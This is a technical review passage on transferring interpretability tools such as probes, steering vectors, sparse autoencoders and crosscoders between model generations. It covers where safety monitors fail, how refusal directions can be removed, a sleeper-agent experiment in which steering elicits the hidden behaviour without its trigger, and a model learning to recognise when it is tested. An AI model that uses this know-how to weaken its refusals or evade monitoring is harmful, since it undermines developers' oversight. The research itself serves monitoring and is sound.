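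None of these experiments used models from a self-consuming loop. Most compared separately trained models, and carrying a tool between those should be harder than carrying it between two neighbouring generations that share their starting weights. The experiments' success suggests that carrying a tool from one generation to the next is feasible, provided that the new model still has the information the tool reads.

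### Fitting a map between two models

Duan's label-free repair works in principle between any two models. From pairs of old and new activations $(x_i, y_i)$ on the same unlabelled prompts, ridge regression finds the affine map that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (x_i W + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalizes large entries in $W$. Without it, the map would fit noise, because $W$ can have over ten million entries and the developer may have only a few thousand prompts.

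The direction of the map depends on the tool. A frozen probe needs a map from new activations back to old ones, as in Duan's repair, but a steering vector acts inside the new model, so it needs a map from old to new. If the vector is the difference between two class averages, the constant $b$ cancels and the carried vector is $(\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B)W$.

The last step is to test the carried tool on fresh labelled cases, because the map's own error doesn't reliably show whether the tool works. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports carrying several tools almost without loss, although the maps explained less than half of the variance in new activations. This is possible because a tool uses only the part of the map that concerns its own direction. For the same reason, a map that explains 95% of the variance could still ruin a probe whose direction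 lies in the other 5%.

The test set also has to be large enough. If a probe truly catches 84% of harmful prompts, a test with 100 of them will usually give a figure between 77% and 91%.

### Tests on 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tested transfer in both directions between every two. They carried a refusal direction, which makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations, a correctness direction, which ranks the options in multiple-choice questions, and a probe for whether a review is positive. For the first two they report recovery,

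$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the result without any tool and $E_{\text{native}}$ the result with a tool built in the new model from labelled data. If the native direction raises refusals from 0% to 80% and the carried one raises them to 60%, recovery is 75%.

ARC and TruthfulQA in the table are sets of multiple-choice questions. A negative value means the results were worse with the carried tool than without it.

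| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same plus prompts of the kind the tool reads | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
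| Tool built in the new model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the ordinary questions brought average refusal recovery to 102%, though the worst of 500 runs reached only 44%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the effect is specific to the carried direction. Model size mattered little. A refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model steered a 70-billion-parameter one as well as the larger model's own direction did.

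For monitoring prompts, the review probe is the most relevant evidence, because the refusal test measures steering. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the probe's threshold, so the threshold must have carried over to the new model too. But the test has about as many positive reviews as negative ones, and a harmfulness monitor that must rarely raise false alarms needs a more precise threshold.

Choosing the map's prompts takes some labelling, because someone has to know which instructions are harmful to pick 16 of each kind. With the same 32 prompts, a refusal direction built directly in the new model recovered 97%, so carrying the old one saved no labelling. Carrying a probe did help for reviews. A probe carried with 10 unlabelled reviews was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the native probe, while one built from 10 labelled reviews was 12.7 points less accurate. On ARC, a direction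 built in the new model from 10 labelled questions recovered 70%, while one carried with 10 unlabelled questions recovered 44%.

A developer who still has the labelled prompts for the old harmfulness probe may not need a map between the two models. A request for a poison recipe is harmful whichever model receives it, so the developer can run the same prompts through the new model and fit a new probe. Carrying a tool over makes more sense if the labelled data is private or lost. It also makes more sense if the labels describe a model's own behaviour, such as whether its answer was correct, because the developer would have to collect those labels again for every model.

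### Why the choice of prompts matters so much

Ridge regression can't learn how to translate a direction along which the map's prompts never vary. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score,

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S_\lambda\rVert}{\lVert \delta\rVert}, \qquad S_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X,$$

where $\delta$ is the old tool's direction and $X$ holds the old model's activations on the map's prompts, with their average subtracted. Along a direction in which these activations have a sum of squares $s$, the matrix $S_\lambda$ multiplies the tool by $s/(s+\lambda)$. This factor is close to 1 if the prompts vary a lot in that direction and 0 if they don't vary at all.

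Suppose the tool is $\delta = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the prompts vary strongly along the first axis but never along the second. The map carries over the first component and drops the second, so $c = 0.8$. If the two models differ only by a rotation, the carried tool ends up 37 degrees away from the native one. More generally, if the models correspond linearly on all the prompts involved, the expected angle satisfies

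$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

where $\kappa \ge 1$ is larger if the true map shrinks the tool's direction relative to others.

The score predicted success well across more than 16,000 runs. Refusal directions with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The score also explains the low recovery on ARC. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC, but they came without answers, and the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a possible answer.

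Coverage has a serious limitation for models in a self-consuming loop because, apart from the choice of $\lambda$, the score depends only on the old model. It would be just as high if the new model had lost the information altogether. Coverage also doesn't predict which pairs of models will have better recovery. With the map's prompts held fixed, it had almost no correlation with recovery across pairs ($-0.05$).

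The loop could also make good coverage harder. If a developer fits the map on text that a later generation wrote, subjects that have become rare in that text will also be rare among the map's prompts. A harmfulness probe would need a separate supply of harmful and harmless prompts.

### Carrying a sparse autoencoder

Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAEs or circuits. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred SAEs from smaller to larger models of the same family. Model stitching means joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a learned map. The researchers fitted maps in both directions at the same time, with a penalty when an activation mapped to the other model and back did not return to its original value.

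To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one maps the large model's activation down, runs the SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up. Since both maps are affine, the three steps combine into a new SAE with weights

$$W_{\text{enc}}' = P_\downarrow W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad W_{\text{dec}}' = W_{\text{dec}} P_\uparrow,$$

plus adjusted offsets. Here $P_\downarrow$ and $P_\uparrow$ are the matrices of the two maps. Every latent keeps its number, so a user can look up its old label.

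The carried SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the large model. One reason is that a small model's activations have fewer dimensions, so a carried SAE can read and write only part of the larger space. This problem would not arise between generations of equal width. The carried SAE was a useful starting point for further training. In Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than an SAE trained from scratch, even counting the compute used for the maps.

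It is less certain whether the old labels still apply. Chen and colleagues found that latents for the structure of a text, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while latents for its meaning transferred either well or hardly at all. One GPT-2 latent that reduces an attention head's activity still did so in the larger GPT-2 Medium, but it could also have the opposite effect there. Transferred steering vectors that make a model answer in another language worked well for some languages and badly for others.

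Their results also show why a successful round trip is weak evidence that a map works. Mapping activations from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B and back raised the smaller model's prediction loss by less than 1%. But when the larger model continued from the mapped activations, its loss was 39% higher than normal. The return map almost perfectly reversed the first map's changes, even though the larger model could not make full use of the mapped activations.

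### Distances to anchor examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a fixed set of anchor examples and describe each new activation by its angle to each anchor's activation:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_i)\rVert}.$$

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 numbers, regardless of the model's width. A developer can apply a probe trained on these lists to any other model after running the anchors through that model. In the main version of their method, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so nobody has to decide which layers in one model correspond to which layers in another.

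Rotating all of a model's activations or scaling them by the same factor leaves these angles unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes them. Anchors therefore probably can't remove the kind of drift that remained after Dingeto's rotation-only map.

The table compares the AUC of anchored probes trained on the monitored model with that of probes carried over from another model. For each new model, Bakker and Louizos first picked the probe that transferred best among the other models, for which they had labels.

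| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Carried from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer to an MMLU exam question, two options | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Right answer to a TruthfulQA question, two options | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe output, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe output, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a partly written mathematics solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

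Losses were larger when they measured how many cases a probe catches at a 10% false-alarm rate. They also moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. The probes ran without technical problems but performed at chance. One would expect the same of a Qwen3-32B probe on K2-Horizon 32B.

Anchored probes can also fail completely. Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from Llama-3.2-3B, where every carried probe was near chance although the model's own probe worked. On the mathematics task, carried probes had an AUC of 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.785. The information was in the model, but the rule learned from other models did not extract it correctly. Detecting this failure requires labelled cases from GPT-OSS-20B.

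Unsafe outputs for testing a monitor can be scarce if the new model is safer. In a test on BeaverTails, probes carried over from older models had an AUC of 0.630 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B, but only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' outputs were unsafe. Among 200 test prompts, that is roughly 2 to 10 unsafe outputs, too few to learn much about how well a monitor works.

The refusal fine-tuning described earlier is the more relevant test for a successor that inherits its predecessor's weights. Anchored probes degraded less than ordinary ones in that test, so they may be a good choice for a developer who expects frequent updates.

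### Finding out what changed

A carried probe detects only the property that someone built it for. To find changes that nobody anticipated, researchers compare two models with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of latents to rebuild the activations of both:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{old}} = b^{\text{old}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{new}} = b^{\text{new}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{new}}.$$

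Latent $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ but a separate direction in each model. If its direction in the old model, $d_j^{\text{old}}$, has a length near zero, the latent seems to represent something that only the new model has.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and found that many apparently new latents described concepts that the base model already had. Early crosscoders penalise the length of a latent's direction in each model, which can shrink a weak direction to zero. In the simplest case, where the latent's activation $f_j$ is 1 and the concept has strength $a$, training chooses the length $d$ that minimises $(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The best length is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$,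 a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.8, while the same concept at strength 0.15 in the base model gets a length of 0, so it looks new in the chat model.

The base model may also represent the concept through a different combination of latents. Minder and colleagues check for both problems by measuring how well a rescaled copy of the supposedly new latent explains the base model's activations. If the latent is truly new, the best scaling factor is near zero. Training the crosscoder to keep only the strongest latents, without penalising the length of their directions, largely solved these problems.

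Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different architectures and reserved some latents for each model. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a latent specific to Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Adding or subtracting the latent's direction changed how much Qwen censored itself. In tests on artificial data, where the differences were known, reserving latents helped find more of them but usually also produced more false alarms.

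A simpler method is available when the new model inherits its predecessor's weights. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues continue training the old SAE and measure how far each latent's direction turns. They do this twice, once introducing the new training text and then the new model, and once in the reverse order. A latent that turns in the second step both times responds to the new model and the new text together.

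In one experiment on a sleeper agent, 169 latents turned by more than about 45 degrees on both routes. Another model judged 12% of them to be related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. But when the experimenters replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model and kept the sleeper-agent text, the share judged to be related was 17%. The latents' labels therefore could not show that the model had changed, but steering could. Adding one latent from the experiment with the real sleeper agent made the model express the hidden behaviour without its trigger, whereas latents from the ordinary model never did.

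In a self-consuming loop, the same design would combine the old and new models with human and synthetic text. This would help separate latents that rotated because the model changed from those that rotated because the SAE saw unusual text. However, Bricken and colleagues warn that all of a model's activations might rotate together without any important change in what the model does.

### How much two autoencoders disagree anyway

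If a developer trains a new SAE for each generation, the dictionaries will differ even if the models don't. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the latents had a counterpart in another run (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025).

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents recurred in nearly all of them and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

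These figures set a noise floor. Suppose that SAEs for generations 0 and 5 share 60% of their latents. If two SAEs for generation 0 share 75%, noise doesn't explain about 15 points of the difference. If those two also share only 60%, the comparison gives no evidence that anything changed. Refitting the old SAE removes much of this noise because both SAEs start from the same point, but it needs its own control, which is to train the old SAE further on the old model for the same number of steps and measure how far its latents rotate.

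Some of the disagreement between runs is harmless. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents were active less often and mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Switching them off did much less damage than switching off a quarter as many stable latents. The unstable latents from different runs also lay in much the same subspace, so part of the disagreement is only a different choice of axes, as in the earlier example with two rotated latents.

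The latents that matter most can still be the least reproducible. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked the latents of GPT-2 SAEs by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run. In GPT-2, a few extremely large activations put 97% of the variance along one direction, and each SAE reconstructs this direction from a different small set of latents. Because these latents make up only about 1% of the dictionary, the result is compatible with the findings of Gerasimov and colleagues.

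The dominant direction also distorts reconstruction scores. An SAE that rebuilds it perfectly but misses 14% of the remaining variance still explains

$$1 - 0.03 \times 0.14 \approx 99.6\%$$

of the total. In Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of everything outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top latents with a counterpart to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

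In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, about 9% of the top 50 latents in Pythia-160M had a counterpart in another run, compared with over 80% in Gemma-2-2B. The five-generation SAE experiment used the same two models, and only Pythia's concepts stayed scattered after refitting. The two results may be unrelated, since Gupte and colleagues used another layer of Pythia and chose latents by a different rule, but their tests are worth repeating without the dominant direction.

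Good scores also don't prove that an SAE has found the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. The table compares these SAEs with fully trained ones.

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
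| How well labels match the latents' activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probes on a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs because the rest of the weights could still adapt. In one version, even the "near random" directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem when the language model is randomised instead. In many settings, SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights had label and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on a trained transformer.

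A developer who checks an old SAE on a new model should compare its score with a baseline, such as the score of partly random SAEs, as well as with its previous score. In the probing test, a fall from 0.72 to 0.70 is small in absolute terms, but it covers two thirds of the distance to the partly random SAEs' score.

### Working out why a tool failed

The table links results on fresh labelled cases to the failures described earlier. Running the same tests on a matched control shows whether synthetic text caused a failure.

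| Result on the new model | Most likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen tool fails and a refitted one works | The activations have drifted | Keep the refitted tool, or carry the old one through a map |
| Both fail | The model may have lost the information | Try other layers and a non-linear probe before concluding this |
| A probe on all latents works, but probes on the top few don't | The information has spread across many latents | Train several new SAEs and see whether any gathers it again |
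| AUC is unchanged, but the number of alarms changes | The threshold is in the wrong place | Set it again with labelled prompts, after checking that users' prompts haven't changed |
| A probe predicts behaviour, but intervening on its direction has no effect | The model may not use what the probe reads | Treat the probe as a detector only, and test wider interventions |
| Separately trained SAEs have different latents | The seeds may explain it | Compare with two SAEs trained on the same model |

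An intervention with no effect may have been too narrow. Bricken and colleagues could not stop a sleeper agent's behaviour by switching off the one latent that best triggered it, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar latents worked.

The intervention can also suit one layer better than the others. When Armstrong and colleagues removed a single refusal direction from every layer of a model, the model still refused 19% of harmful prompts on average, even though the direction came from the model itself. When they used a separate direction for each layer, it refused between 8% and 9%, and directions carried over from another model worked as well as the model's own. A developer who tried only the single direction would have underestimated how much the model relies on such directions to refuse.

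It is unclear how routinely developers make such checks. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that Anthropic compared models' internal representations for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, to track how the model came to recognise when it was being tested. Bakker and Louizos note that developers already use activation probes to guard against misuse of public models, and cite Google's work on Gemini. Neither remark shows whether the companies refit their probes and SAEs for each new model.
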